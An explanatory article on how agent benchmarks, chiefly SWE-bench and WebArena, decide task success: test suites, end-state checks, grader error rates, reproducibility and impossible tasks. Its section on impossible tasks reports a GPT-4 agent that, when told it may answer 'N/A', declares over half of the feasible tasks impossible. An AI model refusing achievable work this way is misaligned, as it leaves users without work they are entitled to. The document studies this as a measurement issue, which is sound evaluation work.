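# How coding and web agent benchmarks define task success: passing a test suite versus checking the end state

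## What it means for a benchmark to say that a task was done

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks and a rule, called the success criterion, for deciding whether each attempt completed the task. The published score is usually the percentage of tasks that the agent completed according to this criterion, so its meaning depends on the criterion.

Two benchmarks from 2023 illustrate the main ways to define task success. SWE-bench gives agents software to repair, then runs tests on the repaired code. WebArena gives them tasks to do on websites, then checks their answer or the final state of the site. Both mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and either result can be wrong.

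### Agents, tasks, environments and graders

An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model reads the current situation, chooses an action such as running a command or clicking a button, receives the result, and continues until it stops or runs out of steps. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a success criterion. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a folder of code, a website, or an airline's booking system. The grader is the program, person, or model that applies the success criterion to one attempt.

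Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) uses a flight booking to show why the grader often has to look at the environment. An agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but it has done so only if a reservation exists in the booking system's database. Anthropic calls the full record of the run the "transcript" and the final state of the environment the "outcome".

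*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from issues and pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. A repository holds a project's code, often on the hosting site GitHub. An issue is a user's written report of a bug or request for a new feature, and a pull request is a developer's proposal to merge a set of changes into the project. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code, and has to write a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. Programmers often check code with unit tests, short programs that each run one piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. SWE-bench counts the issue as resolved if the patch applies and the tests attached to the task pass.

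*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working imitations of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. They come in containers, which are packaged, isolated copies of software that start up the same way on any machine. Scripts reset everything to a fixed starting state, so that one agent's purchases aren't still there when the next agent starts. To check a web page, a grader can use the Document Object Model, or DOM, the tree in which a browser holds the page, with buttons, text boxes and paragraphs nested inside larger elements. The grader can pick one element out of the tree and read its text. WebArena counts a task as done if the agent's answer matches a reference or the website meets the stated conditions.

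### Grading the path and grading the outcome

A grader could instead compare the agent's actions, one by one, with a human's. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) does this using recordings of people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Every recorded action pairs a page element with an operation (click, type or select). At each step, the agent sees a saved copy of the page and the human's earlier actions, even if its own predictions were different, and predicts the next action. A step succeeds if both the element and the operation are correct, and a task succeeds only if every step does.

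This standard is strict. Deng and colleagues' best model got 52.0% of steps right on websites it had seen in training, but completed only 5.2% of the tasks. Some of that gap reflects real mistakes, since one wrong click can ruin a booking, but some of it may not. A shopper can reach the same product through the search box or the menus, and the recording contains only one of those routes. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that their method could fail an agent for taking another valid path. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes limitations in Mind2Web's matching that understated its agent's performance, and reports an average 8% increase in task success rate and element accuracy after accounting for them.

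Path grading remains in use because it needs only saved pages, so it can cover many real websites without anyone rebuilding them. Researchers still use Mind2Web in 2026, though *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) specifies that its task success rate measures completion under an offline comparison of steps, not in a live browser.

Grading the outcome requires an environment that responds to the agent, which takes more work to build, but it lets the agent use any method that achieves the goal. Zhou and colleagues gave this freedom as a reason for checking what they call functional correctness, meaning whether the execution achieved the goal. One of their tasks asks for a route around Pittsburgh's art museums, written into a project's README file. The grader reads the file, and the order in which the agent consulted the encyclopedia and the map does not matter. Jimenez and colleagues likewise wanted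 models to be free to produce fixes unlike the original developer's, and tests offered an easy way to verify them. Anthropic found that requiring a set sequence of tool calls made its tests brittle, because agents regularly came up with valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen.

Both benchmarks still rely indirectly on a human reference. SWE-bench's tests come from the pull request that fixed the issue, and WebArena's annotators wrote down the answers and page contents they expected. A solution that a benchmark's designers did not foresee can therefore fail if its result differs from the one they expected.

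There is also a case for evaluating the path an agent takes. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which extends a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, argues that checking the final state ignores how the agent got there. It uses a language model to judge which part of the task each step served and whether the step made progress. This gives credit for partial work and can locate a failure, which a single yes-or-no result can't do. But a process grader needs a standard for what counts as a good process, and *DynSTEER* (2026) argues that existing process graders mostly rely on one reference path, which is the same difficulty Mind2Web has.

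### From ability to verdict

People usually read a benchmark score as evidence about ability. The score supports that reading only through two intermediate claims, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out as a chain:

ability ⟺ task success ⟺ positive verdict

Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark's designers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader returns "success" if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity fails if an agent can complete the task without that ability, or has the ability but can't complete the task. Outcome validity fails if the grader accepts a task the agent didn't complete or rejects one it did.

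An agent can pass a benchmark task without having the ability the task is meant to test. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated customers, and the airline section includes requests they should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state for such a request is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returned empty responses. It looked up nothing and knew no ticketing rules, but it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A capable agent can also fail because something in the set-up stops it from finishing. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which limits on how often a visitor could contact WebArena's websites had this effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly analyses transcripts alongside success rates, partly because a bug in the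 set-up can make a capable agent look weak.

The second link breaks when a wrong patch passes SWE-bench's tests. Suppose an issue reports that a program crashes on both empty files and very large ones, but the tests try only an empty file. A patch that fixes only the crash on empty files would pass. Zhu and colleagues report this kind of gap even in SWE-bench Verified, a subset whose tests human developers had vetted.

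Graders can also make the opposite mistake and reject good work. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research results, partly because the grader marked 96.12 wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive harness. The grader accounted for only part of that increase, and Anthropic does not say how much.

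The two links are not as separate as they look in the diagram. If completing the τ-bench task just means leaving the database unchanged, the grader was right to pass the empty agent, and the task was a poor test of ability. But if it means recognising that the ticket is non-refundable and refusing for that reason, the agent never completed the task and the grader was wrong. Zhu and colleagues list the case under both headings. Someone has to define "done" before anyone can count a grader's errors.

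A 2025 assessment of ten widely used agent benchmarks found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

### What grading errors do to a score

A false positive is an attempt that the grader marks as a success although the agent did not complete the task. A false negative is an attempt that the grader marks as a failure although the agent did complete it. Four quantities connect these errors to the published score:

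- c, the true success rate: the share of attempts in which the agent completed the task;
- a, the false positive rate: the share of *uncompleted* attempts that the grader accepts;
- b, the false negative rate: the share of *completed* attempts that the grader rejects;
- R, the reported success rate.

Accepted attempts come from two places. Of the completed attempts, the grader accepts a share 1 − b. Of the rest, it accepts a share a. Adding the two gives

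R = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula for language models that grade other models' answers. The algebra doesn't depend on the grader being a language model, so the formula also holds for a test suite or a database query.

In a hypothetical example, an agent completes the task in 60 of 100 attempts, so c = 60%. The grader has a = 10% and b = 20%.

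| | Graded success | Graded failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Task not completed | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The benchmark reports R = 52%, which is eight points too low, and 16 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. The false positive rate, which is the share of failed attempts that the grader accepted, is 4 out of 40, or 10%. The share of reported successes that are false is 4 out of 52, or about 8%. An audit that examines only accepted attempts measures the second rate but misses the 12 completed tasks that the grader rejected.

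If a worse grader still rejects 20% of completed attempts (b) but accepts 30% of uncompleted ones (a), it wrongly rejects 12 attempts, wrongly accepts 12, and reports a success rate of 48 + 12 = 60%. That is the true rate, even though 24 verdicts are wrong. A correct score therefore doesn't prove that the grader is sound. Only comparing individual verdicts with the work itself can show that.

The errors cancel when c = a/(a + b). *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) gives a real example, a program that looks for security flaws in add-on skills for AI agents. On 200 hand-labelled skills, the program missed 17.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. It had flagged 26.1% of skills overall, and correcting for both kinds of error raised the estimated share of vulnerable skills only to 26.5%. The correction was small because, at those error rates, the errors cancel when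 about 25% of skills are vulnerable.

Lee and colleagues note that an imperfect grader of this kind overrates weak performers and underrates strong ones. With a = 10% and b = 20%, the errors cancel at a true success rate of one third. An agent that completes nothing scores 10%, and one that completes everything scores 80%. The formula also multiplies every gap between agents by 1 − a − b, so a true gap of 20 points shows up as 14.

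If a and b are known, the formula can be run backwards:

c = (R − a)/(1 − a − b).

In the first example this gives (52 − 10)/70, or 60%, which is the correct rate. Estimating a and b requires a sample of hand-checked attempts, and estimates made for one agent may not hold for another. Suppose a second agent completes only 55% of its tasks, but its failures look convincing, so the grader accepts 30% of them. If the grader also rejects only 10% of its completed work, this agent scores 63%, above the better agent's 52%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data, when language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better one was worse.

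## How SWE-bench decides that an issue is resolved

SWE-bench checks an agent's patch with tests that programmers wrote to confirm their own fix for the same issue. Jimenez and colleagues built a pipeline that collected finished fixes, kept those with usable tests, and turned each one into a task, so they wrote none of the tests themselves.

### From pull requests to tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started with the 100 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, as of August 2023. From these they chose 12 repositories, including Django (for building websites), Matplotlib (for drawing charts) and scikit-learn (for machine learning). They picked popular projects because these tend to have clear rules for contributors and better test coverage. Coverage matters because SWE-bench grades solutions with the project's own tests, so the grading can't be better than those tests.

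The 12 repositories had 93,139 pull requests, of which 11,407 met three conditions and became candidates. The project's maintainers had to have merged the pull request, accepting the change into their code. It had to resolve at least one issue, which a script checked by searching the title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". It also had to change at least one file with a word like "test" in its path, a sign that the contributor had probably added tests.

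Each candidate task has four parts:

- the codebase as it stood just before the pull request;
- the problem statement, which is the text of the linked issues, without any comments posted after the developer's first commit, since those might give away the solution;
- the test patch, which contains the pull request's changes to test files;
- the gold patch, which contains all its other changes.

A script separated the test patch from the gold patch by file path alone, and nobody checked whether each test was related to the issue. If a developer fixed a bug and changed an unrelated feature in the same pull request, with a test for each, both tests went into the test patch, even though the issue mentioned only the bug.

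Jimenez and colleagues then ran every candidate. For each release of each project, they worked out by hand which Python version and other packages it needed. They installed the old code, applied the test patch and ran the tests. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the same tests. If any of these steps failed, they dropped the candidate, which generally removed about half of the candidates. They also dropped candidates in which no test went from failing to passing, because their tests could not distinguish the fixed code from the broken code.

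One more filter removed tasks whose tests depend on names an agent couldn't guess, which left 2,294 tasks, or about one in 40 of the original pull requests. Django supplies 850 of them (37%) and Flask, a smaller web framework, only 11, so being good at Django raises an agent's score much more than being good at Flask.

### Which tests count

The test command runs every test in the files that the test patch edits. It does not run the repository's whole test suite. Since a test file usually holds many tests that the pull request never touched, the two runs produce results both for the new tests and for their older neighbours. Comparing each test's result before and after the gold patch puts it into one of four groups:

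| Before the gold patch | After the gold patch | Group | Counts towards the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass | Yes |
| Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass | Yes |
| Fails | Fails | Fail-to-fail | No |
| Passes | Fails | Pass-to-fail | No |

The fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch fixed the issue, and SWE-bench's website calls them the "primary signal" for evaluation. The pass-to-pass tests check whether the patch broke something that used to work. The benchmark ignores the remaining tests, which would be unfair to count because the human fix itself fails them.

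The median task has one fail-to-pass test, though the mean is 9.1 and one task has 1,633. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of tasks have at least two, so in the other 60% a single test checks whether the agent fixed the issue. The median number of pass-to-pass tests, which check that the agent hasn't broken existing behavior, is 51.

Running the tests before and after applying the gold patch shows that a fail-to-pass test can distinguish the old code from the developer's fix, but some of these tests turned out to be too weak to distinguish every wrong fix from a right one. The grader can also miss code that a patch breaks, because it never runs tests in files that the pull request didn't edit. The number of tests varies between projects, averaging 245 per task for Matplotlib and 34 for Flask.

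### The filter against unguessable names

Suppose a developer fixes an issue by adding a function called `parse_date_safely` and writes a test that calls it. An agent could solve the same problem with a function called `safe_parse_date`, but the test would fail because the function it calls doesn't exist in the agent's code. The agent couldn't find the expected name in the issue, which was written before the developer named the function.

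Jimenez and colleagues wanted to exclude such tasks because they considered names like these arbitrary and thought that even a human developer might be unable to pass the tests. Python usually reports an ImportError when a test tries to import a name that doesn't exist, and an AttributeError when it asks an object for a function or property that the object lacks. The filter removed every task whose test log from before the gold patch contained either error.

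The filter's main advantage, with thousands of candidates, is that nobody has to read the tests. But it checks for only two kinds of error. A test that requires the exact wording of a new warning, for example, fails in a different way, and tasks with unstated requirements got past the filter.

### The verdict

To grade an attempt, the harness (the program that runs the evaluation) starts from a clean copy of the old code, adds the agent's patch and the test patch, and runs the test command. Let F be the list of fail-to-pass tests, P the list of pass-to-pass tests, and x the agent's patch. Then

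resolved(x) ⟺ applies(x) ∧ (∀t ∈ F: pass(t, x)) ∧ (∀t ∈ P: pass(t, x)).

Here ∧ means "and", ∀t ∈ F means "for every test t in F", and pass(t, x) means that test t passes on the patched code. The published score is the percentage of tasks for which this whole statement is true.

In 2023, many patches failed the condition applies(x), because a patch file has to follow a strict format and models frequently got it wrong. Jimenez and colleagues' harness tried to repair faulty patches by trimming surplus lines and recalculating the line numbers. Even so, only 43% of the patches by Claude 2, an Anthropic model, applied when a search program chose which files the model saw, and the rest scored zero before any test could run.

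The grading code still uses this rule in late 2026, and SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents how it treats results that are neither a plain pass nor a plain failure. A listed test that is missing from the log counts as failed. A test that the project's developers marked as expected to fail counts as passed if it does fail. A skipped test is acceptable on the pass-to-pass list but not on the fail-to-pass list, because otherwise a patch that caused every fail-to-pass test to be skipped would count as a full solution. For six JavaScript projects added to the benchmark later, a test counts as passed unless the log lists it as failed, even if it is missing from the log.

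#### No partial credit

The code also assigns a "partial" status to patches that pass some of the fail-to-pass tests and all of the pass-to-pass tests. These patches get no credit, because only a patch that passes every test in both groups counts as resolved.

Jimenez and colleagues published a breakdown that shows how many attempts this affects. It covers 1,078 patches by Claude 2 that applied successfully, in a setting where the model received the files that the human had edited:

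| Outcome | Fail-to-pass tests | Pass-to-pass tests | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | All pass | All pass | 110 |
| Breaking resolved | All pass | Some or all fail | 26 |
| Partially resolved | Some pass | All pass | 15 |
| Work in progress | Some pass | Some or all fail | 20 |
| No-op | None pass | All pass | 471 |
| Regression | None pass | Some or all fail | 436 |

Sixty-one patches made some measurable progress on the issue but scored zero, the same as the 471 that had no effect on the tests. This group is small partly because most tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so a patch can't pass some of these tests and fail others. The pass-to-pass tests rejected 26 (19%) of the 136 patches that passed every fail-to-pass test. Without the pass-to-pass tests, Claude 2 would have scored 5.9% in this setting instead of 4.8%.

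This strictness makes sense because a maintainer would not normally merge a patch that fixes one bug and introduces another. But when every test must pass, a single unrelated failure is enough to reject a correct patch. Suppose that each of the 52 tests in a typical task has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing for some reason unrelated to the patch, such as a slow machine, and that these failures are independent. A correct patch then passes all of them with probability 0.999⁵², or about 95%, so the false negative rate from this cause alone is 5%. With the 245 tests of an average Matplotlib task, the rate would be 22%. These figures are hypothetical, and real failures often come in clusters, but the calculation shows why so much of the later work on SWE-bench has gone into making the tests run reliably.

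#### Hidden tests

The agent receives the issue and the codebase, but neither the test patch nor the two lists. It can read the tests already in the repository and, if it has tools for running code, run them, so it has a fair chance of noticing when it breaks something. It has to infer from the issue what the fail-to-pass tests will require. If it could read those tests, it could write code that passes them without solving the general problem.

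Agents can misunderstand which tests will be used to grade their work. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI documents its own runs of the benchmark, explains that the group's prompt tells models not to modify the tests, because the repository's own tests will be used to grade the result. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function and update the existing tests to match. The attempt would then fail, even though the code was sound, because the hidden tests would still use the old name.

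### One task from issue to verdict

A Matplotlib user reported a problem with `subplots`, a function that draws several charts in one figure. It has a setting called `sharey`, which controls whether the charts share a vertical axis. The user ran

`fig, ax = plt.subplots(ncols=2, sharey=1)`

and got an error saying that 1 was not a valid value. In Python, 1 and 0 usually work as substitutes for True and False, and the user expected them to work here. The related setting `sharex` had the same problem.

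A developer fixed this in pull request 24362 by replacing a check for whether the value was exactly True or False with a check for whether it was anything other than text, so any number now counts as true or false under Python's usual rules. The developer also removed an old warning and tidied the list of permitted values. The gold patch includes all of these changes.

The listed tests all come from one file, `test_subplots.py`. One of them, `test_shared`, failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so it became the task's only fail-to-pass test. Another 39 tests in the file passed both times and became the pass-to-pass list. The task uses none of Matplotlib's many other test files.

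When Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to Claude 2, it made a smaller change, keeping the original check and adding two accepted values so that the code would take True, False, 1 or 0. The patch applied, `test_shared` and the other 39 tests passed, and the grader marked the issue as resolved.

The developer's code treats `sharey=2` as true, while Claude 2's code still produces an error. But the issue concerned only 1 and 0, which both patches handle, and no listed test failed because of the difference. A grader that compared the patches line by line would have rejected Claude 2's patch.

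By contrast, an attempt at a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, failed. The issue was that the "Other Parameters" section came out in the wrong format when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained, found the right function but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on. One of the tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. That test failed, so the issue counted as unresolved. This seems right, because the patch may have worked for the person who reported the issue, but it would have changed the output for everyone who had left the setting off.

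### The authors' case for the criterion

Jimenez and colleagues argued that a good benchmark needs tasks that are hard for models and answers that are easy to check, and that programming offers both. Earlier coding benchmarks were easy to check but mostly consisted of self-contained problems that take a few lines to solve. SWE-bench uses problems that users had with real software. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The average gold patch changes only 33 lines, so a large part of the work is finding which lines to change.

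The strongest part of the argument is that the tests, like the problems, come from real projects. Someone who knew the software wrote each fail-to-pass test to accompany a fix that the maintainers then accepted. Each of these tests also failed on the old code and passed on the new code in a trial run. Few benchmark designers could write thousands of tests this good for a dozen unfamiliar codebases.

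The second argument is that agents are free to solve the problem in their own way. This lets the benchmark compare simple retrieval systems with agents that run code and explore the repository, and it allows solutions that differ from the developer's. In a scikit-learn task, the code crashed when it received a table of true-or-false values. The developer fixed this with an option of an existing function. Claude 2 wrote a clumsier fix that added a new function to convert the values, and its patch also passed the tests.

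The third argument is that grading takes little time or money, because no person has to look at each attempt. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, a 16-core machine can grade patches for all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection for cheaper runs, in about half an hour, or about 15 minutes if it already has a prepared environment for every task. Epoch AI ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 62 to 73 minutes on one 32-core machine, including the time the models took to write their patches. Each run used 100 to 150 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so running the models probably accounts for most of the expense.

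Jimenez and colleagues also expected the benchmark to be easy to renew, since the pipeline could collect new pull requests that a model had not seen in training. They said this needed minimal human intervention, although setting up the environments took them a good deal of manual work. They wrote that testing alone can't guarantee reliable code, because the models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones.

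### Getting the same verdict twice

A test suite gives repeatable results only if the software around it stays the same. SWE-bench first used conda, a tool that installs a chosen set of Python packages, but the same patch could pass on one computer and fail on another because of differences in the operating system, the user's configuration or the exact package versions. In April 2024 the developers began specifying exact package versions, but the results still varied.

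Two months later they moved the whole evaluation into containers, with a prepared image (a saved copy of an environment) for every task. They tested the new set-up by grading the gold patches (the human fixes), which should pass by definition. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) reports that the gold patch now passed consistently in 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks (99.78%) and in all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. In the remaining five tasks, a submission identical to the gold patch could still be marked as unresolved.

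Grading the gold patch helps anyone who runs the benchmark tell faults in the set-up from faults in the agent, but the check has to be repeated on each new installation. Epoch AI found that the instructions for building the images generally did not specify package versions, so people who follow them at different times can end up with different environments. Some tasks date from 2015 and rely on very old software that may disappear from the internet. Epoch built 2,290 of the 2,294 images and published them so that other evaluators could use identical copies.

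Evaluators have dealt with unreliable tasks by leaving them out, and they haven't all left out the same ones. Epoch AI lists how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified went into several published results:

| Evaluation | Tasks used | Tasks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 484 | 16 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 477 | 23 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 | 11 |
| Later Anthropic models | 500 | 0 |

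Epoch omitted 16 tasks, typically because their tests need internet access, which its containers block, or because their code doesn't work with the specified package versions. It also amended the list of tests for one task it kept.

Leaving out these tasks probably has little effect on scores. When Epoch AI recalculated a published result for GPT-5 Mini without the 16 tasks, the score moved from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, a model that solved all of the other 484 tasks and none of these would score 100% on Epoch's selection and 96.8% on the full set. Epoch considers a gap close to that size unlikely, because at least one model had already solved 11 of the 16 in other runs. For the 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's evaluation, the largest possible gap is 4.6 points.

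SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* explains that the harness flags attempts that probably failed because of the environment, for example because a browser never started, but still includes them in the total as unresolved tasks or errors. This prevents evaluators from improving a score by dropping failed tasks, but it also means that a faulty machine lowers the score of any agent running on it.

An evaluator chooses the prompt, the agent's tools, and how much text the agent can read and write before it has to stop, and these choices may affect scores more than the choice of tasks does. When Epoch AI overhauled its tools, environments and limits in February 2026 and retested several models, their scores rose significantly. Because the set-up affects scores, SWE-bench's leaderboard has a "Bash Only" view, now the default for Verified, in which every model works inside the same small agent program.

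## How WebArena decides that a web task is done

SWE-bench takes its tests from the projects it covers, because programmers already write tests for their fixes. Web tasks such as looking up an old order or asking a question on a forum don't come with tests, so Zhou and colleagues had to write WebArena's checks themselves. They also had to run their own websites so that the checks could access the sites' internal state.

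### The websites and the reset

To decide which websites to build, Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and sorted the sites by purpose. They then built one site for each of the four most prominent categories, using open-source software and, for the most part, data from real websites:

| Site | Software | Contents | The agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
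| Online shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products | A customer with more than 35 orders over two years |
| Forum | Postmill, which resembles Reddit | 95 communities and 127,390 posts | A user with many posts and comments |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories | A developer who maintains several popular projects |
| Content management system for a shop | Magento's administration pages | Magento's sample data | A shop owner who can read and change everything |

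The agent can also use a map of the northeastern United States, a calculator, a scratchpad, an offline copy of English Wikipedia from May 2023, and user manuals for GitLab and Magento. It starts logged in to its accounts. The accounts matter for grading because a question such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo" has a right answer only if "I" refers to a particular customer with a fixed purchase history.

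Each website, including its database, comes as an image for Docker, a program for running containers. To reset a site, the evaluator deletes the running container and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Without a reset, a forum post left by one agent could earn the next agent credit for work it didn't do, though many tasks only involve reading information and leave nothing to undo.

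Zhou and colleagues avoided live websites because their content and settings change without notice and many use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out. Either problem could make one agent's test harder than another's. On WebArena's own sites, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, at least in the formal description of the environment.

At each step, the agent receives the page's address, a list of open tabs and the content of the current page. The content can be a screenshot, the full DOM or an accessibility tree (a shortened DOM that keeps only the elements useful for displaying the page). The agent can click, type, hover, switch tabs or go straight to an address. It finishes with a `stop` action, which includes its answer if the task asks for one. In the original experiments, a run ended after 30 steps, or earlier if the agent produced three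 invalid actions in a row or kept repeating the same action on an unchanged page.

### 812 tasks from 241 templates

Zhou and colleagues required each task they wrote to take more than one or two actions. They considered "click the science subreddit" too simple but accepted "post a greeting message on science subreddit". They also encouraged each other to make tasks unusual by adding constraints, such as creating a Reddit account identical to the user's GitLab account.

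WebArena builds its tasks from templates with replaceable parts. Changing the names of the two sites in the last example gives another task from the same template. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks, an average of about 3.4 each.

The 812 results are not independent pieces of evidence about an agent's ability, because tasks from the same template have much in common even though they can differ a lot in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" requires the agent to copy one repository to the user's account, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires it to copy every repository that Facebook owns. An agent that can't find GitLab's fork button will fail both.

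The tasks fall into three kinds:

- **Information-seeking** tasks ask for an answer in text, such as the date of the last shampoo purchase.
- **Site navigation** tasks ask the agent to reach a page or find an item, such as "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating".
- **Content and configuration** tasks ask the agent to create or change something, such as "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke".

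WebArena grades information-seeking tasks by comparing answers, and the other two kinds by running a program that examines the websites.

### Checking an answer

For an information-seeking task, the scoring function r_info(â, a\*) compares the agent's answer â with a reference answer a\*. Two people worked out the reference answer for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. The comparison can take three forms, and Zhou and colleagues illustrate each with a task.

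The strictest form, `exact_match`, gives a score of one only if the agent's answer is identical to the reference answer. One task asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations, and the reference is "Samantha Jones". The agent has to search the shop's records to find her, but the grader checks only the name. "The customer is Samantha Jones" would score zero by this definition, so the function suits questions whose answers have a standard form.

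With `must_include`, the answer only has to contain the reference. One task gives the phone number 8015551212 and asks for the customer's name and email address. The grader checks that the answer contains both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". The agent can give them in either order and put them in a full sentence.

The third form, `fuzzy_match`, asks a language model whether the answer means the same as the reference. The example task is "Compare walking and driving time from AMC Waterfront to Randyland", with the references "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". A search for the two durations would accept an answer that swapped them and reject a correct answer that gave the walking time as "2 hours 58 minutes".

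Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. In their prompt, they ask it to help a teacher grade a student's answer, and they supply the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer. They also tell it that the student may have used different words. GPT-4 must label the answer correct, incorrect or partially correct. Like SWE-bench, WebArena gives no partial credit, so only "correct" earns a point.

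Using a language model makes the check more flexible, but success then depends partly on which model is the judge. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept the official grader but replaced GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the judge's prompt. A different judge may accept different answers, so scores before and after such a change aren't strictly comparable.

### Checking what the agent did

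For the other two kinds of task, the scoring function is r_prog(s), where s is the sequence of states that the websites and browser passed through during the attempt. Each check uses a locator to fetch the relevant content, then uses `exact_match` or `must_include` again to compare it with the required text.

A locator can be a database query, a call to the website's API (an interface through which programs request data), or a short piece of JavaScript that picks an element out of a page. Zhou and colleagues used whichever was feasible for the task. To write these programs, three of them had to carry out each task in full and examine the states along the way.

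The simpler of their two examples is "Checkout merge requests assigned to me". A merge request is GitLab's name for a pull request, and the user wants to see the list of those waiting for his attention. The locator reads the address of the page the agent is on, and `exact_match` compares it with

`gitlab.com/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze`

where `byteblaze` is the user's account name. The agent can reach this page through the menus or by typing the address. It doesn't have to tell the user anything, and nothing in GitLab's database has to change.

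The other example asks the agent to post a question on the forum about "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to choose a suitable community, write the post and submit it. The grader then works as follows:

1. It examines the last state of the attempt to find the address of the latest post.
2. It opens that page and runs a line of JavaScript, `document.querySelector('.submission__inner').outerText`, which returns the text of the post.
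3. It checks that the address contains `/f/nyc`, which shows that the post is in the New York community.
4. It checks that the text contains "a car in NYC".

WebArena counts the task as complete if both comparisons succeed. The agent can write "Do I need a car in NYC?" or a long post about a planned holiday, as long as the required phrase appears. An agent that writes a suitable question but never submits it will fail, because the locator won't find the post.

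In both examples, the rule has the same structure. If a task has n checks, each with its own locator and required text kᵢ, then

done(s) ⟺ match₁(locate₁(s), k₁) ∧ … ∧ matchₙ(locateₙ(s), kₙ).

SWE-bench similarly requires every listed test to pass. But the typical SWE-bench task has about 52 tests, most of which check that existing features still work, while the forum task has two checks, both about the new post.

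### What the "end state" includes

WebArena's criterion for success is broader in some ways and narrower in others than a comparison between a website's final state and the state it should be in.

Zhou and colleagues define the reward as a function r(a, s) of the agent's whole sequence of actions and all the intermediate states. A check can therefore depend on something that happened partway through an attempt, though the two examples above depend only on how the attempt ends. The definition includes the actions because the agent gives its answer in one of them, the final `stop`. WebArena doesn't compare the other actions with a human's.

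For information-seeking tasks, the grader checks only the text of the agent's answer, because the shop is in the same condition whether the agent names Samantha Jones or someone else. These tasks make up a large part of the benchmark. The published success rates imply that they were 79 (46%) of the 170 tasks that Zhou and colleagues gave to people. On such tasks, WebArena works much like a question-answering test in which the agent has to use a website to find the answer.

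For the remaining tasks, the state may be a database record, the text on a page or the URL. A database record shows that the website accepted a change, but a URL shows only that the agent reached a page.

The grader also checks only what the locator fetches. It doesn't compare the whole database before and after the attempt, so in the forum task it wouldn't detect whether the agent had also edited one of the user's old comments. So in practice, "functional correctness" means that the answer or the fetched content meets the conditions Zhou and colleagues wrote for that task.

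### Tasks that can't be done

Zhou and colleagues included some impossible tasks in WebArena, following earlier work on unanswerable questions, to test whether an agent will admit that it can't do something or make up an answer. One is "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop", which is impossible because the shop's website doesn't give a phone number. Others are impossible because the user lacks permission or the site lacks the necessary feature. The reference answer for all of these tasks is "N/A", and the agent has to give an equivalent response.

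The original experiments showed how hard it is to test for this without affecting the other tasks. Zhou and colleagues first told the agents to answer "N/A" if they believed a task was impossible. With this instruction, GPT-4 recognised 77.78% of the impossible tasks, but it also declared 54.9% of the feasible ones impossible. They then removed the instruction:

| GPT-4 agent | All tasks | Achievable tasks | Unachievable tasks |
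|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 11.70% | 8.63% | 77.78% |
| Without the instruction | 14.41% | 13.02% | 44.44% |

These percentages correspond to 776 achievable tasks and 36 unachievable ones. Without the instruction, GPT-4 recognised 12 fewer of the unachievable tasks but completed 34 more of the achievable ones, so its total rose from 95 to 117. Removing one sentence from the prompt therefore raised the published score by almost a quarter, even though the model and the grader stayed the same.

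### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The best agent in the original WebArena paper completed 14.41% of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues also asked five computer science graduate students to do one task from each of 170 templates. The students completed 78.24%, taking 110 seconds per task on average. They completed 74.68% of the information-seeking tasks and 81.32% of the others.

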